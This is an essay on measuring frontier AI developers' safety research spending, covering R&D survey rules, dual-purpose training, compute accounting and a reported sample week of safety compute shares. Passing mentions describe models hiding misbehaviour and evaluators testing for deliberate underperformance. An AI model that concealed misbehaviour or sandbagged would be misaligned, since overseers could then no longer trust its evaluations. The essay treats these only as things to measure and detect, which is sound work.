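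Whether a statistical office counts AI-driven work could change safety's measured share of research. In the sample week that Anthropic described, safety received 6 percent of the compute for AI R&D but 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven R&D. If AI-driven work used 25 of every 100 units of AI R&D compute, safety would get 6 units, 3 of them for AI-driven work. Excluding AI-driven work would leave safety with 3 of the remaining 75 units, so its share would fall from 6 percent to 4 percent even though the company's work had not changed.

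Excluding only the work that has become routine could have the opposite effect. Chan and colleagues argue that safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research, because it is harder to measure. A model may hide its misbehaviour, for example, so researchers can't easily tell whether they have made it safer. If capability research becomes routine sooner and drops out of the R&D total, safety's share will rise even without any more safety research.

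AI systems may at least improve the records. The OECD worries that software developers revise their work so many times that they can't separate R&D from other work afterwards. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than the same work by people. A company could use those logs to check whether an experiment tested an open question or repeated a known procedure. It would still need a rule for how much human oversight makes the work R&D. The OECD said in the draft that it had no plans to revise the manual wholesale, so that rule would probably have to come from further complementary guidance or from a national office.

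## Separating safety research from other research

The Frascati Manual's five tests don't distinguish safety research from other research, so a statistical office that wanted a safety figure would have to split a frontier developer's R&D total by purpose. That split is harder to make than most of the breakdowns that offices publish.

### The usual divisions

Official surveys most commonly divide business R&D by industry. The statistical office assigns each company to one industry and counts all of its R&D there, so a carmaker's work on driver-assistance software counts as motor-vehicle research. Frontier AI developers would probably all fall into the same one or two industries, with their safety and capability research counted together.

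Research can also be classified by product field, which depends on the product being developed instead of the company's industry. A carmaker's software project could then be counted under computer services. The OECD notes that these figures are less widely available. They also wouldn't help much in separating safety research from other research, because a developer's safety researchers and capability researchers usually work on the same product.

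The manual also classifies research into six broad fields, from the natural sciences to the humanities and arts. Safety and capability research would mostly both fall under computer science. Companies struggle to apply this classification even to simpler subjects. The OECD points out that commercial research combines fields, so software for analysing genes could be computer science or medicine.

Socio-economic objectives come closest to what is needed for measuring AI safety research. Governments use them to divide their research budgets by aim, such as defence, health, energy or the environment, and could add reducing the harm that AI systems cause to the list. But they normally assign each budget item one main objective, which suits a grant for cancer research better than one for a training method that makes a chatbot both more useful and less dangerous.

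Each of these divisions puts every dollar in one category, so the parts add up to the total. The split by type of research works the same way. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference* reports that American companies spent $635.5 billion of their own money on R&D they performed in the United States in 2023. That total consists of $36.9 billion for basic research, $89.8 billion for applied research and $508.8 billion for development.

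A purpose question asks what part of a company's R&D served a named aim or technology, and the company can count the same dollar in its answers to several such questions. A project on sensors for wheat fields could count towards both agriculture and software. This suits safety better, because the office doesn't have to treat every project as having a single aim. However, readers can no longer subtract one answer from the total and assume that the rest had nothing to do with that aim or technology.

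### The American question about software

The American business survey's question about R&D for software shows how much the answers depend on the instructions. It asks what percentage of the company's R&D was for software products or for software embedded in other projects or products. This includes software that the company sells or licenses, internet applications that bring in revenue, software that runs inside the company's other products, and software that has no future use beyond the single R&D project it was written for.

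The survey's instructions then require the company to include the total cost of any R&D project with software applications, even if the project has other applications. Suppose a company spends $10 million developing a hospital scanner that uses a trained model to find tumours, with $3 million going on programmers and the rest on physicists, detectors and test equipment. The company should report the whole $10 million as software R&D, and also as AI R&D if the AI question follows the same rule. According to the survey, the percentages for software, biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI can therefore add up to more than 100.

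The share of nearly 43 percent for 2021 came from this question. It is the share of R&D in projects that involved software, so the cost of developing the software itself was presumably lower. The 2023 share was similar, at about 42 percent ($302 billion), counting both the R&D that companies paid for themselves and the R&D that others paid them to do. The shares for the four technologies add up to about 75 percent nationally, but they could easily exceed 100 percent at a company that builds AI models, since nearly all of its AI research is also software research.

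Under the full-cost rule, a company only has to decide whether a project involves software. It doesn't have to estimate how much of an engineer's week went into the software, so two companies with the same projects should give about the same answer. But the answer is a poor measure of how much effort went into the software.

*Implementing the OECD Frascati Manual* (Galindo-Rueda and Bassols, 2022), a set of voluntary questions for business surveys, proposes asking how much of a company's R&D expenditure "corresponds to work on" new software and databases. That wording seems to cover only the cost of the software work. The scanner company might honestly answer $3 million to the OECD's question and $10 million to the American one. If one country modeled its AI safety question on the OECD's and another used the American approach, we would learn very little about the companies by comparing the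 two countries' figures.

The OECD recommends that statistical offices let the software category overlap with others, because neither industry nor field of science identifies software R&D. American finance and real estate companies, for example, devote a high share of their R&D to software. The OECD also thinks offices needn't ask about software often. A question on AI safety would probably have to be annual, since a developer can reorganise its research several times between less frequent surveys.

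### Questions about AI, energy and the environment

The same American survey asks about AI. American businesses performed about $29 billion of AI R&D in 2021, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector*. The figure rose to $37 billion in 2022 and $64.8 billion in 2023. Companies paid for $62.4 billion of the 2023 amount themselves. AI's share of all business R&D rose from about 5 percent in 2022 to about 9 percent in 2023. A newer AI figure may be available, because SSTI's *Useful Stats* reports the survey's 2024 total for all business R&D, $765 billion.

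A rise of 75 percent in one year is striking when total business R&D rose by only 4.4 percent, according to *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. Some of the rise is surely real, but ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and a company that had called its work "statistics" or "analytics" may well have called it AI a year later. More than half of the AI estimate in both years also comes from imputation, in which statisticians fill in missing answers, and from giving extra weight to companies that did respond. In addition, some companies stopped reporting ineligible spending in 2023. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics believes that this made a meaningful difference to the total, so the true growth in AI's share is hard to measure.

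The labels companies use for safety research would drift in the same way. If "alignment" became fashionable or embarrassing, companies could report a large change in safety research without reassigning any researchers. A statistics office could limit this by keeping its list of examples fixed for several years and, whenever the list changed, asking companies to reclassify the previous year's projects under the new list.

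The AI results also show why the industry split is a poor substitute. The center's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* attributes a third of AI R&D in 2022 to manufacturing, including $5.1 billion at makers of semiconductors and other electronic components. Software publishers accounted for $3.8 billion. Using the software industry's R&D as a proxy for AI research would therefore have missed most AI R&D and included much non-AI work.

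A second American survey, the Annual Business Survey, asks companies whether they do any AI R&D. For 2021, 1 percent of businesses answered yes. Among companies with at least 10 employees that did AI R&D, the 12 percent that were large performed 89 percent of it. A yes-or-no question about safety research would be even less informative, because every frontier developer would answer yes.

In the American survey, companies report their AI R&D as a single total, without breaking it down by purpose. The $64.8 billion presumably includes safety research, along with work on chips, advertising and fraud detection. The survey's questions on application areas are a closer precedent for separating out safety research. These questions, included in odd-numbered years, cover the amount of R&D for energy, environmental protection, defence, health and agriculture. In 2023 companies performed about $42 billion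 of R&D for energy and $11 billion for environmental protection, including pollution abatement.

Environmental protection is the best comparison with AI safety, because both aim to prevent harm and both can be hard to separate from making a better product. A paint with fewer toxic fumes, for example, may also dry faster and sell for more. Companies reported $11 billion of R&D on environmental protection, or 1.6 percent of business R&D, but it is unclear how many left out projects like the paint because they considered them ordinary product development.

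Some evidence suggests that companies find this kind of question difficult. For R&D that companies paid for themselves, the center marks the estimates for environmental protection, software, nanotechnology and AI as more than half imputed or reweighted. It does not mark the estimates for energy, defence, health, agriculture and biotechnology this way. The second group mostly matches industries or product lines, which companies already track in their accounts, while the first group cuts across them. AI safety clearly resembles the first group. The pattern could have other explanations, such as a few large companies skipping particular questions.

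An office could avoid asking companies at all. In *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) multiply broad investment totals by the estimated share that involves AI, which they derive from patents, university programmes and workforce statistics. For the United States, they estimate about €90 billion of AI R&D in 2023, or roughly $97 billion at that year's average exchange rate. That is about 50% more than the survey figure, but the two aren't strictly comparable because the method covers public as well as private investment.

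This approach makes sense for AI in general, which thousands of organisations work on, but it would be a bad way to measure safety research at frontier developers. Companies have much less reason to patent a test for deception than a faster chip, and a national average would hide the differences between developers. Because there are only a few frontier developers, asking them directly would also cost relatively little.

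### What belongs in the safety category

A survey question about the purpose of research needs a definition that a company's staff can apply. Researchers have published many lists of AI safety problems, but the lists differ in what they include.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) focuses on accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour, and lists five problems. A system may cause damaging side effects while pursuing its goal, or earn a high score in a way its designers didn't want. It may do something dangerous while trying out new actions, or fail in situations unlike those in its training. The fifth problem is how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money.

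*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses four headings. Robustness is about withstanding attacks and unusual events, monitoring is about detecting dangerous behaviour or hidden functions, and alignment is about giving systems the right objectives. The fourth, systemic safety, would surprise a statistician because it includes using machine learning to defend computer networks and to help institutions make better decisions.

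*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a meeting of researchers from several countries, follows the stages of a system's life more closely. It covers assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use.

All three lists would include research on making a model pursue the right goals. They differ more on work that protects people from other people. A new technique for spotting customers who want help with a biological weapon doesn't fit easily into the 2016 list, since the customer intends the harm, but it fits the other two. An AI tool that finds security holes in hospital software fits the 2021 list, though many people would call it a cybersecurity product. It may well make the world safer without making the AI system itself less likely to cause harm.

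For a company that sells such tools, the choice of list could affect its measured safety spending more than any change in its research. Suppose it spends $20 million on preventing accidents, $20 million on preventing misuse and $60 million on AI for cyberdefence. Its spending on safety research is $20 million under a definition limited to accidents, $40 million if misuse counts, and $100 million if cyberdefence counts too.

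Broad headings suit these lists, which were meant to attract researchers to neglected problems. But a survey has to leave some work out, so it needs exclusions as well as examples. Defining AI safety research as work to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm would include the misuse technique and exclude the cyberdefence tool, but people could still disagree about what counts as "serious". Research on stopping a chatbot from insulting customers probably falls outside the definition, while research on stopping one from encouraging suicide falls inside, even though the two teams may use the same method.

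Robustness is the broadest heading and would need the most careful wording. A self-driving car that copes with snow is safer than one that doesn't, and it also sells better in snowy countries. If a survey counted all reliability research as safety research, it would include much ordinary product development. The survey could instead count reliability research only if the company began it because a failure could cause serious harm, and ask for the document in which the company gave that reason.

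### Training that makes models safer and more useful

Even with a clear definition, work that serves two purposes is hard to classify. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People rank several answers to the same request. The developer trains a second model to predict the rankings, then adjusts the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

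Training a model on people's preferences makes it safer if they prefer honest answers and refusals to help with crimes, and more useful if they prefer clear explanations and working code. They usually judge both safety and usefulness, and the developer trains one model on the result.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, reports both effects. The trained models made up facts less often than GPT-3, the model they started from, and produced less toxic text when asked to be respectful. People also preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Getting users to prefer a model over a hundred times smaller is a large commercial gain. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT.

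The main purpose of this research is therefore hard to determine. The researchers may have cared mostly about alignment, while the managers who approved the computing time cared mostly about the product. The results don't settle the question either, because the research helped with both.

Other safety research can have the same problem, though usually to a lesser degree. An interpretability team may find out why a model makes arithmetic mistakes, which helps other staff fix them. A test of whether a model can break into computers also measures its programming skill. Some capability research improves safety as a by-product, for example by making a model less likely to misunderstand instructions.

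*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) looked for this overlap in the test results of dozens of language models. It used a statistical method to combine each model's scores on common capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, into a single measure of general capability. It then checked how closely the models' ranking on this measure matched their ranking on various safety tests.

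Scores on many of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability. For example, more capable models tended to do better on popular tests of truthfulness and knowledge of ethics. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on those tests and announce progress on safety, which is what Ren and colleagues meant by "safetywashing". Tests of social bias had a much weaker link with capability. More capable models looked more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

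The study is two years old, and developers have since replaced many of the models and tests, so the exact correlations shouldn't carry much weight today. The method is still useful. If a company claimed that a $50 million project was safety research because it improved the score on a safety test, an office could check whether that score improves anyway as models become more capable.

However, a statistical office can't use the study to decide how to divide spending. The study compares finished models, and a correlation between two scores doesn't show why anyone did the research behind them. Interpretability research may produce no test score. A project can be a sincere attempt to make models more truthful even if the score it improves tracks capability. R&D surveys generally classify work by its aim, and it makes sense to classify safety research the same way.

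The effects still matter to anyone who uses the figures. Gan considered a regulator that has to fix a developer's safety share before knowing how well safety research works. In the cases Gan tested, committing early has little downside if safety research doesn't also advance capability. If it does, the rule's downside changes, and so do the allocations the regulator can accept. A regulator would therefore want to know how much of a reported safety figure is dual-purpose, which a single number would not show.

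### Three ways to count dual-purpose research

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on work that all meets the OECD's criteria for R&D. It spends $30 million on interpretability, $40 million on new tests for dangerous capabilities, $200 million on training methods that serve both safety and capability, and $730 million on research that serves only capability.

A survey could assign each project to its main purpose. If the developer considers capability the main purpose of the training methods, its safety research consists of interpretability and the new tests, which total $70 million. The survey could instead split the cost of the training methods between safety and capability. If a quarter of that work is for safety, another $50 million counts. Or the survey could follow the American software question and include the full cost of every project that serves safety.

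| Rule | Safety | Capability | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | 7% | 93% | 100% |
| Apportion a quarter of dual-purpose work to safety | 12% | 88% | 100% |
| Include the full cost of dual-purpose work | 27% | 93% | 120% |

The highest safety figure is almost four times the lowest, although the research is the same. Someone who wanted a third of the R&D budget to go to safety would think this company was close to that share under the full-cost rule and far below it under the main-purpose rule.

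The main-purpose rule is the simplest and the strictest. It gives the company no credit for a small safety element in a large commercial project. Its weakness is that a company can greatly change its reported safety share by reclassifying one project. If the training methods form a single project and the developer reclassifies their main purpose as safety, its share rises from 7 percent to 27 percent. An honest company could make that change after a new manager took over.

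This rule also rewards companies for separating safety work from other work. The developer could put the training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests into a separate $50 million project and report 12 percent. That would be fine if the work really was separable. But it may be better for the people who design the training to think about safety from the start, and a company that works that way could get no credit under this rule.

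Apportioning comes closest to what most readers probably imagine a safety figure to be, but finding a basis for the fraction of spending to count is difficult. For training from human feedback, a company could use the share of comparisons that concern honesty or harm. An auditor could check that share, but it may not match the share of spending, because comparisons about harm may need expensive experts and the computing costs cover all the comparisons together. Researchers could instead estimate how they divide their time, but a researcher who is improving safety and other qualities at once can't separate the hours spent on each.

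Companies would have an incentive to raise the fraction. In the example, raising it from 25 to 50 percent increases the safety share from 12 to 17 percent without any change in the research. An office could prevent this by setting one fraction for all companies, much as the OECD's convention on clinical trials avoids arguments about individual trials. A fixed 25 percent would be inaccurate for most projects, but the same rule would apply to every company. Companies could then raise their safety share only by moving capability projects into the dual-purpose category, and they would have to move $40 million of spending to add one percentage point.

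The OECD's treatment of first-of-a-kind equipment suggests another basis, which is to count only the extra cost. If the developer would have spent $180 million on the training methods purely to sell a better product, the remaining $20 million is the extra cost of safety, and safety's share comes to 9 percent. This method is attractive because it measures what the company gave up for safety, but it relies on a guess about what the company would have done otherwise, which is even harder to audit than a division of staff time.

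Including the full cost requires the least judgement about amounts, since the company only has to say whether a project serves safety. It also counts safety work wherever it happens, but it is the easiest rule to exploit. If the developer adds a $1 million safety experiment to a $300 million capability project and keeps the project's total cost the same, the whole $300 million counts and the safety share rises from 27 to 57 percent. This weakness is tolerable for software in the American survey because nobody gains much from a high software figure, but a safety figure would attract far more attention. An office that used the full-cost rule would at least need a threshold, such as requiring safety to have been a written aim when the company approved the project.

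No single rule seems good enough, so a survey could ask for two figures. The first would be the percentage of R&D that went to projects whose main purpose was to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. The second would be the percentage that went to other projects that also had this as a written aim. The developer in the example would answer 7% and 20%. Readers could use the first figure for dedicated safety work alone, or add the second if they think integrated work counts.

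Asking two questions would also reveal changes that a single question would miss. Suppose the developer moves $20 million from interpretability to the dual-purpose training methods. Under the full-cost rule, its safety share stays at 27 percent. If a quarter of the dual-purpose spending is counted as safety research, the share falls only slightly, from 12 to 10.5 percent. With two questions, the first answer would drop from 7 to 5 percent and the second would rise from 20 to 22 percent, making clear that the developer has moved money from research that mainly serves safety to research that also helps it sell its product.

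### Checking the labels by machine

An office that asked these questions would want a way to check the answers without reading every project file. The OECD has experimented with software that classifies research from written descriptions, but so far only on government-funded research.

In an early trial, the OECD drew up a list of terms that indicate AI research and searched for them in 13 funding databases from eight member countries and the European Union. This can work for a subject with a distinctive vocabulary, but it would be less reliable for safety research because the same words appear in other kinds of research. "Robustness" may refer to resisting attacks or to a product working on old phones, and "alignment" has a technical meaning in translation software.

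Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, instead trained a machine-learning model to predict, from a project's description, how relevant the researchers themselves considered their work to the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' list of aims such as ending hunger and slowing climate change. The team then ran the model on the project descriptions in Fundstat, the OECD's database of publicly funded research.

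Two features of this work would suit AI safety. The model can link one project to several goals, as a survey question with overlapping purposes does. It also identifies basic research that may help with a goal, which is useful because much interpretability research is basic.

For a safety survey, each developer could give the office a short description of every large project, its cost, and the company's own label of mainly safety, partly safety or neither. A classifier would then label the same descriptions. If the two labels for an expensive project differed, the office's staff would ask the company to explain. The classifier would be most useful for checking whether companies label similar work the same way. For example, it could help the office find cases where two developers described nearly the same training method but only one called it safety research.

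The classifier should not overrule the companies. The OECD's model was trained on researchers' opinions of their own work, so if researchers tend to exaggerate its social value, the model's results will probably have the same bias. An AI safety classifier trained on companies' labels would likewise reproduce the companies' labeling habits. It would be better to train it on labels from independent researchers who don't know which company wrote each description. Even these researchers would often disagree about dual-purpose work, and the office should find out how often before it treats a disagreement between the classifier and a company as a sign of error.

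The descriptions are the weaker point, because a company that knew a machine would read them could mention safety in every one and use its own AI models to find the wording that scored best. The office could make this harder by asking for the proposal that managers read when they approved the project, since staff wrote it to get funding from their own company. After a few years of surveys, though, staff might start writing proposals with the office in mind too.

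A classifier also can't determine how much money to count. It might correctly label the $200 million of work on training methods as relevant to safety, but a project description won't show whether safety accounts for a tenth of the cost or half of it. To estimate that share, the office would still need the company's records of what its staff and computers were doing.

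## Counting money, staff and computing power

Once a company has decided which of its projects are safety research, it still has to report how large they are. The OECD asks for two measures, spending and staff time. Compute is probably the largest cost of research at a frontier developer, but it is counted only as part of spending, and the amount counted in any one year depends on how the company paid for it.

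### What the two measures include

The main money figure is intramural spending, which consists of current and capital costs. Current costs are for things the company uses up within a year. They include pay (with bonuses, pension contributions, payroll taxes and stock options), materials, electricity, short software licences, rent for buildings and equipment, and a fair share of overheads such as insurance. Capital costs are for things the company will use in research for more than a year, such as laboratories and machines.

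Including stock options makes sense for most companies but could distort the figures for AI developers, whose value can change quickly. If a developer's share price doubles and it gives each new safety researcher the same number of shares, its reported spending on safety research will rise even if it hires no more people than before.

The OECD wrote in 2015 that pay is generally the largest current cost of R&D, but this is probably not true for frontier AI developers. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) describes Anthropic's R&D expense as mostly compute.

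The staff figure is in full-time equivalents, which measure working time. If a developer has ten researchers who work only on interpretability and twenty engineers who each spend a quarter of their time on safety training, it has thirty people on safety research but fifteen full-time equivalents.

The OECD counts people as research staff only if they contribute directly to the research. It leaves out canteen, security and central computer department staff, and puts a share of their cost under other current costs. The engineers who keep an AI developer's shared chips running may well be left out too. Capability research probably uses far more of those chips than safety research does, so leaving the engineers out would make safety's share of staff look a little too high.

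Companies also have trouble counting staff. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics says a known source of error in the American survey is that companies count employees differently, including whether they work on R&D full time or part time. When the survey changed in 2008, the reported number of full-time-equivalent scientists and engineers dropped unexpectedly, possibly because the new instructions were better. A first survey of safety staff would probably have similar problems, so its early results should be treated with caution.

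### Paying an outside evaluator

Suppose a developer pays an independent evaluator $5 million to invent a test for whether a model is deliberately underperforming. The evaluator spends all of it on the research.

When a developer pays an outside evaluator $5 million for research, the evaluator reports the amount as intramural spending and names the developer as the source. The developer reports the same $5 million as extramural, so the national total includes it only once. The OECD relies on the report from the performer, in this case the evaluator, partly because the performer knows more about the work. The evaluator knows how much of the money went on research instead of routine testing. If the developer pays in December and the work starts in March, the evaluator can also put the spending in the right year.

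Adding up intramural spending works well for a national total, but it can mislead someone comparing developers. A developer that invented the test itself would report $5 million more intramural spending than one that hired the evaluator, although both paid for the same research. Many people would prefer that a developer hire the evaluator, because the evaluator is independent. To compare developers, an office could instead add up the research each one paid for, whether its own staff or outsiders did it. That would still count each dollar once, as long as the office didn't add the evaluators' figures too.

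The OECD also separates payments that buy research from payments that give the funder no research in return. The $5 million for the test is a purchase, while a donation to a university's safety group is a transfer. The distinction is useful here because a developer has much less influence over research it funds with a donation.

Evaluators who work inside a developer are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) announces a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The OECD treats on-site consultants who contribute to a company's own research as external personnel and counts their fees towards the company's intramural spending. But an evaluator who works in Anthropic's office on her own employer's study is doing her employer's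 research. Much of the work Anthropic describes, such as verifying safety practices and reporting incidents, probably isn't R&D in either case.

The evaluator may also use the developer's chips for free. It would then have no compute cost to report, and the developer might omit it too because the research wasn't its own. The OECD discusses a similar problem with public institutions that occupy buildings rent-free. It suggests that statisticians may estimate the market rent, taking care that the owner and the occupier don't both report it. An office could do the same for donated compute if it decided beforehand which side should report it.

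### Renting or buying the same chips

Two developers can use identical chips for identical research and report very different spending in a given year. For example, Lab A might rent compute for safety research at $100 million a year for four years, while Lab B buys hardware for the same use and pays $400 million in the first year. This example ignores electricity and maintenance and assumes that Lab B's hardware is worthless after four years.

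Under the OECD's rules, rent is a current cost, so Lab A reports $100 million every year. A purchase is a capital cost, which the company must report in full in the year it occurs. The company must also leave out depreciation, the annual charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. Lab B therefore reports $400 million in the year of the purchase and nothing in later years.

| Spending reported, in millions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
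|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, renting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lab B, buying, under the OECD's rule | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lab B, buying, if it reported depreciation instead | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An office that followed the OECD's rule would report that the two labs' combined spending fell from $500 million in the first year to $100 million in the second, even though both labs were still using all their chips. If each lab also spends $900 million a year on other research, all of it on current costs, safety's share of research spending stays at 10 percent at Lab A but drops from 31 percent in the first year to zero after that at Lab B.

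The OECD chose this rule because it wants to measure transactions that a company can trace, not the economic cost of owning and using equipment. The rule distorts national totals little because thousands of companies buy equipment at different times, so the peaks in spending largely even out, but they wouldn't among a handful of frontier developers.

For the American survey, listed companies instead start with the R&D expense in their accounts, which under American accounting rules normally includes depreciation on research equipment. Lab B's R&D expense would presumably include $100 million a year in depreciation on its chips, the same as Lab A's rent. The survey also collects capital spending on R&D, so the $400 million would appear there in the first year. Adding the two figures would count Lab B's chips twice.

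Depreciation is the better choice for comparing developers' safety research because it roughly follows the use of the chips, but it depends on how long the company expects them to last. If Lab B assumed six years instead of four, it would report about $67 million a year and appear to spend a third less than Lab A. An office could reduce this problem by setting one lifetime for all developers' chips.

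An office could do this without abandoning the manual. The OECD already recommends that surveys either ask for depreciation on a separate line or clearly tell companies to leave it out, because many companies include it in their internal R&D accounts and might report it by mistake. An office that asked for it separately could publish the standard figure and a second one that replaced capital spending with depreciation.

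Anthropic has five-year equipment leases for some of Google's chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Accountants sometimes treat a long lease much like a purchase with borrowed money, recording amortisation (the equivalent of depreciation for leased assets) and interest instead of rent. The OECD includes lease payments in current costs but excludes amortisation and interest. A company that filled in the questionnaire straight from its books could therefore leave out nearly all the cost of leased chips.

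The example also assumes that each lab obtains chips specifically for safety research. Anthropic has only its shared pool, and its accounts divide the cost among serving customers, R&D, and sales and marketing. The company doesn't disclose how it does this. The OECD recognises this kind of problem with new buildings that a company uses partly for research. The research share is often hard to quantify, so statisticians often ignore it. If they did the same with data centres, they could miss most of the cost of safety research.

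Even a correct purchase figure can mislead later. If Lab B moved all its chips to serving customers in the third year, the OECD's figures would still show $400 million of safety research in the first year, without showing that the research had stopped early. An office would need to know how the chips were being used to find that out.

### Counting compute directly

A survey could ask for compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of all the compute it uses. Each entry would give the number of GPU-hours and details such as the type of chip. The company would weight the hours by chip type, since newer chips do more work per hour. It would then classify the entries and publish each category's share of the total.

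Measuring computing power in GPU-hours would treat Lab A and Lab B alike and remove differences in price. Google designs its own AI chips and rents some to Anthropic, presumably at a profit, so Google may pay much less for an hour on the same chip. The OECD values research at the price the company actually pays, so the same experiment could cost more in Anthropic's figures than in Google's, even though it used the same number of GPU-hours.

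Dean and Larsen designed their method to check whether companies were slowing down capability research, so it mainly separates capability research from everything else. In their example, capability research falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent. A safety survey would need to divide the remaining compute further, because it also includes serving customers and monitoring. Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. That should be accurate enough to confirm the fall in their example. But if the error is 6 percent of all compute, it could be as large as the compute used for a developer's entire safety programme.

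Compute is easier to count than to classify. A cloud provider can tell whether a customer's chips are training a model or running one, as Gan notes, but the purpose of the training is harder to see. A job meant to make a model more honest may use the chips in the same way as one meant to make it better at chess. The customer would have to record the purpose when it started the job, or work it out afterwards from other documents.

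### Anthropic's sample week

Anthropic has shown that a frontier developer can produce a compute figure for safety. On 17 September 2026 it published measurements of how much of its R&D is done by AI systems, how well it oversees its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and how it allocates compute. Safety accounted for about 6 percent of the compute for AI R&D and 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven R&D from 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026).

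The 6 percent is a share of research compute and leaves out the chips that serve customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, or about 66 percent, went to training, research and internal use. If the split was similar in the July week, about 4 percent of all compute went to safety, and Anthropic spent roughly $360 million on compute for safety over those six months. This estimate is very rough, because some internal use isn't research and the sample week came after the six months ended.

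The 12 percent is a share of a narrower total. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), describes that total as research carried out by AI itself, while Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) refers to compute guided by AI agents. These descriptions might cover only the compute that runs the agents, or also the compute for experiments the agents start. In either case, if AI-driven research is part of the R&D total, it can't have used much more than half of the R&D compute that week, because 12 percent of a larger amount would exceed all the safety compute that Anthropic reported.

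The two denominators are easy to confuse. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went towards safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. Safety's share of all compute was probably below 6 percent, but a reader could easily take the reported range as that share. "Monitoring" is also too narrow, because Infobae lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of the safety work.

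Anthropic called its figures conservative. Soni reports that the company classified compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. This resembles the rule of counting each project by its main purpose, with ties going to capability. A statistical office might still report a lower figure for safety, because Anthropic's safety category includes evaluation, and running an established test before a release usually isn't R&D.

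A single week can't show whether 6 percent is typical. A developer might use 100 units of research compute in a week, 6 of them for safety and 40 for one large training run. If the run had finished a week earlier and those chips had gone to customers, safety would have received 6 of 60 units, or 10 percent, without its researchers doing anything differently. A company could also choose to report a flattering week. There is no sign that Anthropic did, and 6 percent is not an obviously flattering figure.

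Covering a whole year, as R&D surveys normally do, would solve most of this problem. A year of compute data shouldn't be much harder to collect than a week of it, because computers can log their work automatically, although someone still has to classify it. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and let the embedded evaluators monitor them. Other developers could publish similar figures, but these might not be comparable. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method.

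### What each unit shows

The choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of denominator. A developer might have 1,000 research staff, who cost $1 million each, and $4 billion of research compute. If it assigns 120 of the staff and 6 percent of the compute to safety, safety's share is 12 percent by headcount but 7.2 percent by total spending on staff and compute.

| Unit | Safety research | All research | Safety's share |
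|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, in full-time equivalents | 120 | 1,000 | 12% |
| Compute, at cost | $240 million | $4 billion | 6% |
| Money, for staff and compute | $360 million | $5 billion | 7.2% |

The company could truthfully advertise 12 percent, and a critic could truthfully reply that it was 6.

Staff time shows where a company puts its scarce researchers, and it is a fairly good measure of work that depends more on ideas than on large experiments. Anthropic warned that compute is an imperfect measure in its own figures because some safety research relies more on human expertise. A low compute share is therefore weak evidence of neglect if a company has a large safety team with all the chips it can use, but much stronger evidence if that team is waiting for chips.

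Compute shows more clearly what the company is giving up, especially at Anthropic, which has said that customers want more compute than it has. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. This average covers all its compute, including research, so it doesn't show how much one more chip would earn. But the sales Anthropic gives up for safety research could well be worth more than the chips cost, which a spending figure wouldn't show.

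Money is the only one of the three units that can combine staff and compute. It also allows comparison with other industries and with targets for safety's share of budgets. But as compute takes up more of the budget, safety's share of money gets closer to its share of compute. If the developer in the table doubled its research compute to $8 billion and changed nothing else, safety's share of money would fall from 7.2 to 6.7 percent, closer to its 6 percent share of compute.

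Shares can also hide changes in the amount of research. In Gan's scenario, a developer's compute doubles every six months. If safety's share fell from 6 to 4 percent over that period, safety researchers would still have a third more compute than before. They might have made a lot of progress, but capability research would have grown faster.

AI systems are making staff time a less informative measure of research. Mint reports that by August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. None of them would appear in a count of full-time equivalents, because the OECD counts people. The money figure would include the chips they run on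 under compute costs.

Readers need both staff and compute figures to tell whether a company has cut safety research or shifted it to agents. If the developer in the table replaced 30 of its 120 safety researchers with agents, safety's share of staff would fall from 12 to 9 percent, which looks like a cut. If safety's share of compute rose from 6 to 10 percent over the same period, the agents have probably taken over the work. If the compute share fell too, the company has probably cut safety research.

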